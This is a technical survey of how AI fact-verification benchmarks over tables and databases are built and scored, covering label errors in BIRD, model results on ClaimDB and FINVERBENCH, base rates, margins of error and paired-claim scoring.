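A query can easily omit the step that adds up the pupils by city. *MARS-SQL* (2025) prints the work of an agent (a model that can act in several steps) on the same BIRD question. Its first query ranked individual schools and returned Markleeville, Oakland and Palermo, each with an enrolment of 1. The agent treated the 1s as likely placeholders, excluded them, and settled on Bishop, Kingsburg, Oakland, Williams and Compton. Oakland and Compton are large cities that appear only because each has a very small school.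 All of the agent's queries ran without an error message, and the paper presents the episode as successful sanity checking.

*SLM-SQL* (2025) shows a model with 1.5 billion parameters making a similar mistake. The model had to choose between two incorrect draft queries, one that ranked individual schools and one that ranked cities by their largest school. It chose the first, even though that query's results listed Oakland twice, a sign that something was wrong.

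A verifier that relied on either list would reject the true claim. It would also reject GPT-5's false claim that Lee Vining, Trona and Keeler have the lowest enrolments, and would get credit for that. A wrong query rarely returns a result that exactly matches a false claim, so bad queries will lower a verifier's score more on true claims than on false ones.

### The panel of judges and the errors it could not see

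Three smaller models from companies other than OpenAI (Phi-4, Grok-3-mini and Mistral Small) reviewed every claim. The researchers left out OpenAI's models because a model tends to rate its own writing too highly. The judges checked whether the label was right and whether the claim made sense on its own. For unanswerable claims, they also checked for leaked table or column names and whether the claim was of the stated kind. The researchers discarded any claim that at least one judge objected to, which removed about 14% of the claims. The judges flagged 5.6% for a wrong label.

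To test the panel, the researchers annotated 150 claims by hand and found four bad ones, all of which the panel had caught. This is weak evidence, since a panel that catches only half of all bad claims would still catch all four about 6% of the time. None of the four had a wrong label, so the test doesn't measure how well the panel detects wrong labels.

The judges also had to treat BIRD's answers as correct, so they could not detect BIRD's own mistakes, of which there are many. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, report errors in 52.8% of an official 498-question subset of BIRD's development set. They also corrected 48 of 100 questions sampled at random from the full development set, and in 41 of those 48 the query itself was wrong. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate manual check that revised a smaller share, 412 of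 the full set's 1,534 questions (27%).

These errors can change a ranking. On the corrected sample, a system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first.

ClaimDB's test claims all come from this development set, which the researchers chose because others had already worked on cleaning it. Probably fewer than 48% of the labels are wrong, because a faulty query can still return the right answer and GPT-5 can correct a faulty question. For example, BIRD's notes equate grades 1 through 12 with K-12, which Jin and colleagues count as an error because K-12 includes kindergarten. The school claim refers to K-12, which matches the enrolment column, so its label is still correct.

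When a query returns a wrong answer, any claim written to match that answer is false but labeled *entailed*. Claims written to contradict the answer will usually still be false and therefore correctly labeled. Most of the wrong labels that ClaimDB inherits from BIRD should therefore be on claims labeled *entailed*.

### How thirty models did

The test set has about 1,000 claims, split evenly among three labels, so guessing would score about 33%. The claims cover only 11 of the 80 databases because BIRD's development set covers only 11. Each model worked as an agent with one tool, which could run any SQL query on the claim's database. The model could use the tool up to 20 times, and exceeding that limit counted as a failure.

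GPT-5-mini had the highest accuracy at 82.7%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 (80.9%) and Gemini 3 Flash (80.1%). Seventeen of the 30 models scored below 55%. The best open model was gpt-oss-20b at 74.0%, and no other open model scored above 68%. GPT-5 wrote the claims, which might have helped GPT-5-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from other companies, scored within three points of it.

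The open models tested all had fewer than 70 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were among each company's smaller, cheaper models, so the results don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do. In March, *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) noted that no evaluation of frontier models included a test of database use.

*LuthorSQL* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from November. Its test has 240 questions about eight databases built from data published since July, too recent for most models to have memorised. Anthropic's Opus scored 92.1%, with 13 questions that reviewing models had thrown out as faulty counted as misses. It must therefore have answered 221 of the other 227 correctly, or 97%. The questions often name the column to use, which makes them easier than BIRD's, and answering a question is a different task from judging a claim. Even so, a leading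 model would probably score well above 82.7% on ClaimDB, unless wrong labels kept its score down.

### Queries that run and verdicts that are wrong

Among the best models, 93% of GPT-5-mini's queries and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's ran and returned results. The few failed queries were spread evenly between right and wrong verdicts, which suggests that syntax errors were not causing the wrong ones.

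Haiku is a stronger example, because more than half of its errors came on claims where every query worked. The best models averaged roughly four to eight tool calls per claim. With eight queries per claim and 1% of them failing, at most 8% of claims would involve a failed query, but Haiku got 19% of its verdicts wrong. As in the school example, the queries ran correctly but didn't compute what was needed to check the claim.

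Errors of this kind should fall mainly on true claims, and they do. The published scores imply that GPT-5-mini made about 172 errors:

| Correct label | Claims | GPT-5-mini's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailed | about 333 | about 82 |
| Contradicted | about 333 | about 16 |
| Not enough information | about 333 | about 74 |

GPT-5-mini almost never answered "not enough information" when the database could settle a claim, so it must have called nearly all of the 82 supported claims it got wrong false. But wrong labels inherited from BIRD would produce the same pattern. If one supported claim in ten were mislabelled, about 33 of the 82 would be explained. Checking the 82 claims by hand would take a few days and would show how much of the gap between GPT-5-mini and a perfect score comes from the model's errors rather than wrong labels.

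Models that averaged fewer than four tool calls, or more than eight, generally did worse. Some weaker models made up answers to many claims without querying the database, despite instructions to look up the tables first. A long session can fill up with data, because one careless query can return hundreds of thousands of tokens. This comparison is across 30 models, so it doesn't show that stopping a given model after eight calls would help it.

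The size of the context window probably matters too. Several of the Qwen models had windows of only 40,000 tokens, which one bad query would overflow. One of them, Qwen3-32B, scored 57.4%, while Qwen3-Coder-30B, with a window of 256,000 tokens, scored 67.2%. Training on code may explain some of that difference. Anyone who wants to measure judgment more than context size could have the tool cut off long results and tell the model when it does.

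### Claims the database cannot settle

GPT-5 wrote three kinds of unanswerable claim. These are from the school question:

- *Out-of-schema* claims depend on something the database doesn't record, such as whether most families in Hyampom choose homeschooling.
- *Counterfactual* claims describe what would have happened, such as whether a new campus in Pinecrest would have lifted it out of the bottom five.
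- *Subjective* claims express a judgment, such as that Emigrant Gap has the most nurturing schools of four named cities.

Some out-of-schema claims, which the database has no data to check, are too easy to recognize. A database of crimes obviously won't show whether the commander of a Chicago police district has a law degree. It is harder to tell that the database can't check a claim that crimes in that district disproportionately involve tourists, because a crime database might well describe the victims. To find the harder claims, the researchers measured how close each claim was in meaning to the question and answer it came from. They drew the test set's out-of-schema and counterfactual claims from the closest quarter.

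Some models judged too many claims unanswerable, and others too few. The last column shows how often each model chose "not enough information" across the whole test, calculated from its published precision and recall. The correct share is 33%.

| Model | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | False claims rejected | Unanswerable claims recognised | Share called unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
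| GPT-5-mini | 82.7% | 75% | 95% | 78% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 80% | 95% | 68% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% | 67% | 69% | 86% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5% | 58% | 66% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 31% | 31% | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 41.6% | 17% | 12% | 95% | 84% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.6% | 6% | 5% | 98% | 93% |

GPT-4o-mini almost never abstained, while Qwen3-1.7B almost always did. The researchers describe this as a difference between commercial models, which avoid abstaining, and open models, which abstain too often. That holds for the strongest models of each type, but GPT-4.1-nano, a commercial model, abstained on 84% of claims.

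A model may abstain too often mainly because it can't write useful queries, rather than out of caution. Without them, it lacks the information to judge a claim, even though the database contains it. Abstaining too rarely is more worrying in practice, because the user gets a definite verdict on a claim that the data can't settle. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave such verdicts on nearly a third of the unanswerable claims.

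Some unanswerable claims can also be identified without any data, from phrases like "most nurturing" or "if Pinecrest had opened". Such subjective and counterfactual claims make up two-thirds of the unanswerable ones in the test set. A program that recognised all of them by their wording and called every other claim false would be right on 222 unanswerable claims and 333 false ones out of 999. That is 56%, which is better than 17 of the 30 models did with the database.

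GPT-5-mini evidently didn't take this shortcut in its run without the database, where it scored 36.7%. Its macro-F1 was 0.253, below the 0.333 expected from random guessing, which suggests that it gave most claims the same label. The run is therefore only weak evidence that the wording of the claims doesn't give away their labels. A simple classifier like the one Wang trained on TabFact would be a better check. Reporting accuracy separately for the three kinds of unanswerable claim would also show whether models recognise missing data or only opinions and hypotheticals.

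### When the verifier must also find the table

ClaimDB gives the verifier the right database, whereas a fact-checker usually has to find it and may need several. The ClaimDB paper cites Donald Trump's statement in August 2025 that Washington had 41 homicides per 100,000 people and that this was the highest rate in the world. According to the paper, this can be checked against the city's crime records, but those give only the number of homicides. Checking the rate also requires a population figure, and checking the comparison requires data on other cities.

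The task in the OECD dataset, described in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, includes this search. The dataset has 78,503 claims in English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi, based on 434 tables of economic and social statistics that average nearly 600,000 rows each. Programs picked out six types of notable facts, such as a country ranking among the top five on some measure or a figure rising for at least eight years running. A Qwen3 model then put each fact into words. To make false versions, the researchers changed a number, a rank or a length of time, or reversed the direction of a change.

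Native speakers reviewed 317 of the claims and rated about 90% of the English, Chinese and Spanish ones as good, but only 66% of the Hindi ones. Some of the Hindi complaints were about a phrase the researchers later decided was acceptable.

The researchers' verification system splits a claim into parts, finds the table whose description is closest in meaning to each part, and has a model write a query for that table. It then judges each part from the query results and combines the verdicts. On the 317 reviewed claims, its accuracy was 15.5% when it had to find the table and 36.0% when the researchers supplied the right one. Leaving out the claims rated as bad raised these figures to 20.4% and 42.7%.

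Finding the data was the main obstacle. Over the full test set, the system picked the right table for 32% of the parts and retrieved the right data for 18%. Even with the right table, it found the right rows a little more than half the time. One likely reason is that the model saw at most 20 of the values in each column. If a query has to filter on the exact name of a measure and that name isn't among the 20, the model must guess, and a wrong guess returns nothing. An empty result looks the same whether the data are missing or the filter is misspelled. Of the system's verdicts, 53% were "not enough information", although the data existed for every claim.

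The low accuracy figures seem to come from testing almost entirely on true claims. The retrieval rates for each verdict imply that the system answered "true" about 9% of the time and "false" about 38% of the time. Its accuracy on the full test set was 9.3%, almost exactly the share of "true" answers. With equal numbers of true and false claims, some of the "false" answers would have been correct and the accuracy would have been higher. If this reading is right, a program that accepted every claim would score about 100%, and the figures can't be compared with ClaimDB's. The paper's suggestion that false claims were easier for the system would also be weaker, since its "false" verdicts would mostly be mistakes.

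*DSABench* (2026) tests agents on 815 tasks that involve choosing among several databases, and scores the steps separately. It reports that agents that find the right sources often still fail to complete the task.

ClaimDB and the OECD dataset don't include long passages of text, so they leave out the mixture of tables and prose that makes a filing difficult. *Evergreen* (2026) comes closer by testing claims about large collections of customer reviews and support conversations. One claim is that at four airlines, more than 15% of customer complaints are about flight delays. A query can count the complaints, but only after a model has read each conversation and decided what the complaint was about. If an airline's true share is close to 15%, a few misread conversations could change the verdict even though the query is correct.

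## Scoring verdicts: chance, false alarms and uncertainty

After a run, the evaluator computes a score by comparing the verdict on each claim with the correct label. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same verifiers in different orders.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test has 55 true claims and 45 false ones, and a verifier gives these verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
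| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True claims | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| False claims | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right, here 75%. The other measures take one label at a time. *Precision* is how often the verifier is right when it gives that label, and *recall* is the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

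$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. For example, a precision of 10% and a recall of 100% give an F1 of 18%, although their ordinary average is 55%.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 50/70 = 71% | 50/55 = 91% | 80% |
| False | 25/30 = 83% | 25/45 = 56% | 67% |

*Macro-F1* is the average of the two F1 scores, here about 73%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound claims that the verifier rejects, here 5 out of 55, or 9%.

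Many papers report precision, recall and F1 only for the label they call "positive", but that label differs between papers. A positive is a true claim for Jacovi and colleagues and a detected error for Panda. The verifier above has a recall of 91% by the first convention and 56% by the second. The term "false positive rate" is even easier to misread. By the first convention it is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts (20 of 45, or 44%), and by the second it is the false alarm rate of 9%.

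### What guessing earns

A score of 70% on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims sounds like knowing 70% of the answers. But a verifier that knows a share *k* of the answers and flips a coin for the rest will have an accuracy of

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

With *a* = 0.7, *k* is only 0.4. The verifier answers 40% of the claims correctly without guessing and guesses on the other 60%, getting half of those right. With three equally common labels, only a third of guesses are right, so 70% accuracy corresponds to *k* = 0.55.

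The coin model is a simplification. A verifier that overlooks the note in the sales example gets the verdict wrong because of that omission, not because it guessed. If all of its errors were of that kind and none of its correct verdicts were luck, it would be able to verify the full 70% of claims. The share a real model can verify is probably between 40% and 70%, and accuracy alone isn't enough to work out where in that range it falls.

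Guessing can also be lopsided. If 55% of the claims are true, as in CoverBench, a program that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 55%. Its precision for true claims is 55% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 71. It never answers "false", so its F1 for false claims is 0, and its macro-F1 is the average:

$$\frac{71 + 0}{2} \approx 35$$

Jacovi and colleagues put this baseline at 0, which is right only for the F1 of the label that the program never uses. A program that ignored the evidence and answered "true" at random 90% of the time would have a macro-F1 of about 42. A strong preference for one label could therefore produce a score in the low 40s, like a few of the 2024 results on CoverBench, without any understanding of the evidence.

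### The margin of error

A test is a sample of the claims that somebody could have written, and a different sample would give a different score. For an accuracy *a* on *n* claims, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on CoverBench's 733 claims has a 95% margin of error of 3.3 points, so it could easily have been 67% or 73%. If the model flips a coin whenever it doesn't know the answer, that margin means it knows between about 33% and 47% of the answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims.

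Scores on parts of a test are much less certain than the overall score. About 32 of CoverBench's claims come from TACT, its smallest source, and a score of 70% on those has a margin of error of about 16 points. A table that breaks results down by source, topic and type of reasoning will nearly always contain some striking differences that are due only to chance.

The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but a model's verdicts on claims about the same document are often right or wrong together. If a model misreads one company's table, it may misjudge every claim about it. This makes the true margin of error wider, and the number of documents is a better guide to it than the number of claims. ClaimDB's thousand or so test claims cover only 11 databases.

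The margin also leaves out variation between runs. *PriorProof* (2026), which compares ways of judging how novel a mathematical proof is, reports that a GPT-5-mini judge changed its decision on 17 of 100 presentations between two runs with identical settings. Such changes partly cancel out in the total, so the score moves by less than 17 points, but this doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

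A larger sample does not correct wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier will score about 95%, no matter how many claims the test contains.

### Statements with one wrong number

FINVERBENCH, which Panda ran in the spring of 2026, shows how misleading a single score can be. It uses the accounts of 43 large American companies. A program took the figures from the machine-readable versions of their annual reports and arranged them into a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement for each company, with an average of 37 figures for the current year.

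To make a faulty version, the program changed one figure, usually by 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, up or down at random. Some changes broke a sum within one statement. Others broke a link between statements, such as the rule that net income must be the same on the income statement and at the top of the cash flow statement, or made a figure from the previous year disagree with its counterpart.

This produced 1,985 sets of statements, of which 97.8% were faulty, so a program that flagged every set would have been 97.8% accurate. To compare models, Panda therefore drew a smaller sample with all 43 sound sets and 65 faulty ones. In three of the faulty sets, the altered figure was not displayed, so no reader could have found the error. Excluding these left 105 sets, 43 sound and 62 faulty.

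Fourteen models judged all 105. A conventional program that checks 15 accounting rules did the same. The last column is calculated from the published rates:

| Verifier | Faulty sets flagged | Sound sets flagged | Accuracy | F1 for errors | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% | 71.4% | 68.1 | 71 |
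| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 65.7% | 76.3 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 61.9% | 60.8 | 62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 59.0% | 65.6 | 57 |
| Seven other models | 100% | 100% | 59.0% | 74.3 | 37 |

The seven models in the last row are MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. All of them flagged every set of statements as faulty, so their accuracy of 59% equals the share of faulty sets in the sample (62 out of 105).

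These seven have a higher F1 than Gemma, Maverick and the rule-based program, even though those three could tell some sound statements from faulty ones. Accuracy doesn't separate the seven from Maverick either, since Maverick also reached 59.0% but made quite different mistakes. The seven rank last on macro-F1 because their F1 for sound statements is zero. The two columns of flags are more informative than any of the three scores, and readers can calculate the scores themselves if a paper prints those columns.

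### Why sound statements looked wrong

The models' arithmetic was mostly correct. Panda checked the explanations for GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real gaps between the numbers on the page. On Cisco's balance sheet, for example, GPT-4.1 added cash, money owed by customers and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and noted that the stated total for current assets was $35.0 billion. It treated the $16.8 billion difference as an error, but that amount was in items, such as prepaid expenses, that the shortened statement left out.

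GPT-4.1 passed only two of the 43 sound sets, those of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible figures happened to add up approximately.

The rule-based program had the same problem. With its original 15 rules, it raised no false alarms because the sound statements satisfied those rules by construction. When Panda extended it to 30 rules, including some that depend on items not shown, the program caught every error but also flagged every sound statement.

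The prompt probably caused much of the problem. Its checklist included the question "Does Cash + AR + Inventory = Total Current Assets?", where AR is accounts receivable (money owed by customers). For most large companies the answer is no, whether or not the statements contain an error. The models were told to flag only genuine errors, but they weren't told that the statements were incomplete.

The checklist can't fully explain the false alarms, because Claude Sonnet 4 received it too and raised none, while MiniMax M2.5 flagged everything even under two other prompts without a checklist. Nobody has reported the same comparison across prompts for the other models. Panda also wrote a version of the prompt that warns about omitted items, but left testing it to later work. Until someone tests that version, the result is good evidence that many models will follow a flawed checklist to a wrong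 conclusion, but doesn't show much about how they would do with a sensible one.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4, even though they are newer. Default settings may have contributed, since the newer models ran through a command-line tool with no control over how long they reasoned. Anyone who depends on a low false alarm rate should measure it again after changing the model or its settings.

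### Rounding and the limits of 43 statements

Claude Sonnet 4 got a perfect score partly because the altered figures were left unrounded in statements that otherwise used whole millions. Some of its explanations mentioned the odd decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures like the rest, the model caught 49 of the 62 errors (79%), again with no false alarms.

A few of the 13 misses may not be model errors. The prompt told models to ignore differences of up to one unit, and a 0.5% change to a $100 million figure is half a million, which falls within that limit if the figures are in millions. Only two other models have rounded results. Qwen 3 235B's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%.

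The absence of false alarms is less reassuring than it looks, because there were only 43 chances to raise one. The ordinary formula for the margin of error is useless here, since it gives zero whenever the observed rate is zero. Panda used the *Wilson interval*, which behaves better at the extremes. For zero events in *n* trials, its upper limit is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{43 + 3.84} \approx 8.2\%$$

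This result is therefore compatible with a verifier that wrongly flags one sound document in twelve. To lower the limit to 1%, the model would have to pass about 380 sound statements without a mistake.

The cases are also much easier to read than a real filing. Each has a few dozen figures, no notes and at most one error. But someone falsifying accounts would usually change several figures so that they still agree with each other.

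### When errors are rare

In the sample, 59% of the statements were faulty. A company that checks its reports before publication would hope for far fewer, and that changes what a flag means. If a share *π* of documents contain an error, and the verifier has recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 5% of 1,000 documents contain an error, and the verifier has Claude Sonnet 4's recall of 79% and a false alarm rate of 8.2%, the upper limit for that model. It flags about 40 of the 50 faulty documents and misses the other 10. It also flags about 78 of the 950 sound documents, so only about a third of its flags are right.

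With a false alarm rate of 1%, 81% of the flags would be right, and with a rate of zero, all of them would be. A test with 43 sound statements is too small to distinguish these situations, although the first would mean two wasted investigations for every useful one.

For models with more false alarms, the drop from the test to ordinary use is drastic:

| Verifier | Flags that were right in the test | Flags that would be right if 5% of documents had errors |
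| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 64.4% | 6% |
| The seven that flagged everything | 59.0% | 5% |

Precision depends on how common errors are, so precision on a benchmark is nearly meaningless elsewhere unless errors are equally common there. Recall and the false alarm rate carry over better, because recall is measured only on documents with errors and the false alarm rate only on documents without them. But they carry over only if real errors are about as hard to find as the ones in the test.

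It also matters whether the rate is per claim or per document. A verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims sounds careful. If a report makes 100 claims, all of them sound, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

That may be acceptable if a person can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, as with a wrong page reference, but it would be a serious problem in a system that blocks any report with a flagged sentence.

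### Scoring true and false versions as a pair

Another way to avoid rewarding a model for favoring one verdict is to write a true and a false version of every claim and give credit only when the model judges both correctly. In the sales example, the false claim "Comparable sales rose by more than 5%" would be paired with the true claim "Comparable sales rose by less than 5%". A model that always answers "true" gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs, while flipping a coin for each claim gets 25% of the pairs right on average.

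*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) used this rule for NoCha, a test of claims about novels. People who had recently read a book wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed only in a detail. The test has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens and were nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time.

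NoCha's website gives an example from a fantasy novel. In the true claim, a character named Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a key opens, and in the false claim she can. The key is actually a cure for poisoning. One model labelled the true claim false on the grounds that the key did not come from a particular wooden chest. The false claim mentions the same chest, but the model's answer to it did not include this objection.

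GPT-4o did best in 2024 with 55.8% of pairs. The published counts also reveal how the models failed:

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% | 2.2% |
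| Command R, short prompt | 74.4% | 44.3% | 22.5% | 73.7% | 3.8% |

In nearly all the pairs these models failed, they got one verdict right, which means they called both claims true or both false. A verifier that misread the story and applied its misreading consistently would have got both wrong. Claude 3 Opus leaned towards "true" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "false", so their accuracy on single claims (73% and 69%) doesn't show that they tended to make opposite errors.

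When pairs with two wrong verdicts are this rare, pair accuracy is close to 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the accuracy on single claims. For GPT-4o this formula gives 53%, and the actual pair accuracy is 55.8%. A large drop from single-claim accuracy to pair accuracy is therefore mostly a result of how the two scores are calculated, and shouldn't count as a second weakness.

A guesser that answers "true" with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches the 25% baseline only when *p* is one half. Karpinska and colleagues report that no open model did better than chance, and Command R scored 22.5%. But Command R accepted 74% of the true claims and at most 56% of the false ones, so it had learned something from the books. Its preference for "true" kept most of that from showing in its pair score.

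*Ties*, meaning pairs in which both versions get the same verdict, can also count for half. In *Euston* (2026), a model trained to stop agreeing with false mathematics gave different verdicts to the two members of 41% of 200 pairs, and it was right on 84.1% of those. With half credit for ties, its score over all the pairs is 64.0%. Under NoCha's rule it would be about 34%. The paper warns against quoting the 84.1% alone.

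The 97.4% human score on NoCha is based on individual labels, not pairs. New annotators who had read the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels. If their four disagreements fell in different pairs, the human score on pairs would be about 95%, still far above the scores of models at the time.

NoCha also suggests that verifiers reject true claims when retrieval misses the evidence. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the excerpts that a keyword search had picked. It rejected 66% of the true claims with five excerpts, 43% with 25, and 34% with 50. It also rejected more of the false claims with five excerpts (90%) than with 50 (80%), presumably because it was rejecting most claims. A team that tuned its search step on false claims alone would therefore choose five excerpts, the setting that rejected the most true claims.

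By February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led on NoCha with 67.4%, according to *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025). Pham, Chang and Iyyer also trained small models on synthetic pairs of claims about older novels. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 27.9% to 76.0% on pairs made in the same way, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. They attribute the difference to the synthetic claims, which a model wrote from outlines that lack the small details readers ask about. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, so 67.4% is a poor guide to a current model's score.

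### When the system knows about the pairs

*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes pairs from claims in 180 scientific papers by keeping each claim's wording and altering the table or figure, for instance by changing a cell or swapping two column names. Because the claim is identical in both versions, a model can't infer the label from its wording. A model that ignores the evidence and always gives the same claim the same verdict never gets both verdicts in a pair right.

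OpenAI's o4-mini had a macro-F1 of 81.7 on the tables in the test set, while two human annotators averaged 87.9 on a sample of 45 table items. The model got 65.6% of pairs right on the tables and 60.6% on tables and figures together.

*SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98.2% of pairs right in a competition on the same data, but this score probably isn't comparable with o4-mini's. The system groups items with identical claims and, because one of the two must be true, labels whichever version the models score higher as "supported". On the development set, this step alone raised the pair score of a group of models from 72.2% to 93.5%.

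Their paper doesn't state whether the 98.2% relied on the same step, but the scores suggest it did. Getting two verdicts right is normally harder than getting one, so pair accuracy should be well below the score on single items. Here pair accuracy was slightly higher (98.15 against a macro-F1 of 98.01), as happens when the system forces one "supported" and one "refuted" verdict in every pair, so that both are right or both are wrong. Forcing also raises the pair accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 50%.

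The competition's rules allowed this, and Bao and colleagues disclose how much it contributed. But someone checking an annual report isn't given two versions and told that exactly one is sound, so a pair score predicts performance in practice only if the verifier judges each version separately.

The development file also leaks the answer, because it always lists the supported version first. Claude Opus 4.8, when shown both versions and asked which one supported the claim, chose correctly 97% of the time in the file's order and 82% with the order reversed. Any side-by-side comparison should therefore be run in both orders, and count as a decision only if the model picks the same version both times.

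### Comparing two models

When two models are tested on the same claims, only the claims that one got right and the other got wrong are evidence of which is better. Most claims are easy for both or hard for both. The margin of error for a single score doesn't account for this overlap, so it is the wrong tool for comparing them.

*McNemar's test* uses only those. If model A alone is right on *b* claims and model B alone on *c*, two equally good models should split them about evenly, like coin flips. For large numbers, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level if

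$$\frac{|b - c|}{\sqrt{b + c}} > 1.96$$

Suppose model A leads model B by 22 claims out of 733, or 3 points. If the models disagree on 60 claims, split 41 to 19, the lead divided by the square root of the number of disagreements is 2.8, which is convincing. If they disagree on 300, split 161 to 139, the ratio is 1.3 and the lead could easily be luck. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two scores alone, but they can if the individual verdicts are published.

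When a test set is small, a wide gap between two methods may be due to chance. In *PriorProof*, a language-model judge agreed with human raters on 60 of 76 pairs of proofs and the paper's own method agreed on 53, a gap of nine percentage points. On 15 pairs only the judge agreed with the raters, and on 8 only the paper's method did. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.21 under an exact McNemar test, so the comparison doesn't settle which is better.

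At the other extreme, Panda compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4.1 on the 105 unrounded cases. Claude alone was right on 41, all of them sound statements, and GPT-4.1 alone on none. The probability of such a split by chance is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{41} \approx 9 \times 10^{-13}$$

This rules out luck in the choice of statements, but the checklist could still be the cause. Both models received the same one, and the test didn't measure how they would compare with a different one.

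Comparing many models creates a further problem. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, and if all fourteen were equally good, a 5% threshold would still declare four or five of the differences significant on average. Panda used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

$$\frac{0.05}{91} \approx 0.00055$$

Claude Sonnet 4's lead over each of the other thirteen models remained statistically significant after the correction, but most of the differences among those thirteen did not. Seven of them had given exactly the same verdicts. An ordered list of all fourteen would have implied a ranking that the data don't support below first place.

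## Testing whether the reasoning behind a verdict is right

Accuracy, macro-F1 and pair scores all compare labels, so a correct verdict reached by luck scores the same as one reached by sound reasoning. Stricter tests also require the verifier to identify the evidence it relied on, locate the error, or explain why the verdict follows.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Take the false claim from the sales example, "Comparable sales rose by more than 5% in 2024". The table gives $388m for 2023 and $412m for 2024, and the note adds that the 2023 figure leaves out $14m from one unit. Here are four ways a verifier might check the claim:

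| What the verifier does | Rise it finds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds the missing $14m to 2023 | 2.5% | Refuted |
| Subtracts the $14m from 2024 | 2.6% | Refuted |
| Overlooks the note and misreads 388 as 398 | 3.5% | Refuted |
| Overlooks the note | 6.2% | Entailed |

Three of the four verifiers reach the right verdict, but only the first has a good reason for it. The second noticed the note but misused it, because the $14m is the unit's 2023 sales and its 2024 sales are not given. The third overlooked the note, which makes the rise look too large, and misread a digit, which makes it look smaller, so the two mistakes cancel. The fourth made only one of those mistakes but reached the wrong verdict, so it scores worse than the third.

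Some claims don't test whether a verifier used the deciding evidence. For example, a verifier that never saw the note would still correctly accept the claim "Comparable sales rose in 2024."

Guessing adds to the problem. A verifier that flips a coin whenever it can't reason soundly makes, on average, as many lucky guesses as unlucky ones, so at an accuracy of *a*, the share of its right verdicts that are luck is

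$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

This comes to 43% at an accuracy of 70%, 25% at 80% and 5% at 95%. Real errors aren't coin flips, but the formula gives a rough sense of what share of correct verdicts could be lucky guesses when accuracy is middling.

Correct verdicts reached by luck should be more common on false claims than on true ones. If a claim gives an exact figure, almost any miscalculation produces a different number, so the verifier rejects the claim, which is the correct verdict if the claim is false. An evaluator with time to read only a few explanations should start with those for false claims that the verifier rejected.

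### Naming the evidence

The least demanding extra requirement is that the verifier list the passages and cells that support its verdict. The evaluator compares this list with the annotators' list using precision (the share of the verifier's items that are on the annotators' list) and recall (the share of the annotators' items that the verifier listed).

In the sales example, the annotators' list contains the two sales figures and the note, which decides the claim. A verifier that names only the two figures misses the note but still gets a precision of 100%, a recall of 67% and a fairly high F1 of 80%.

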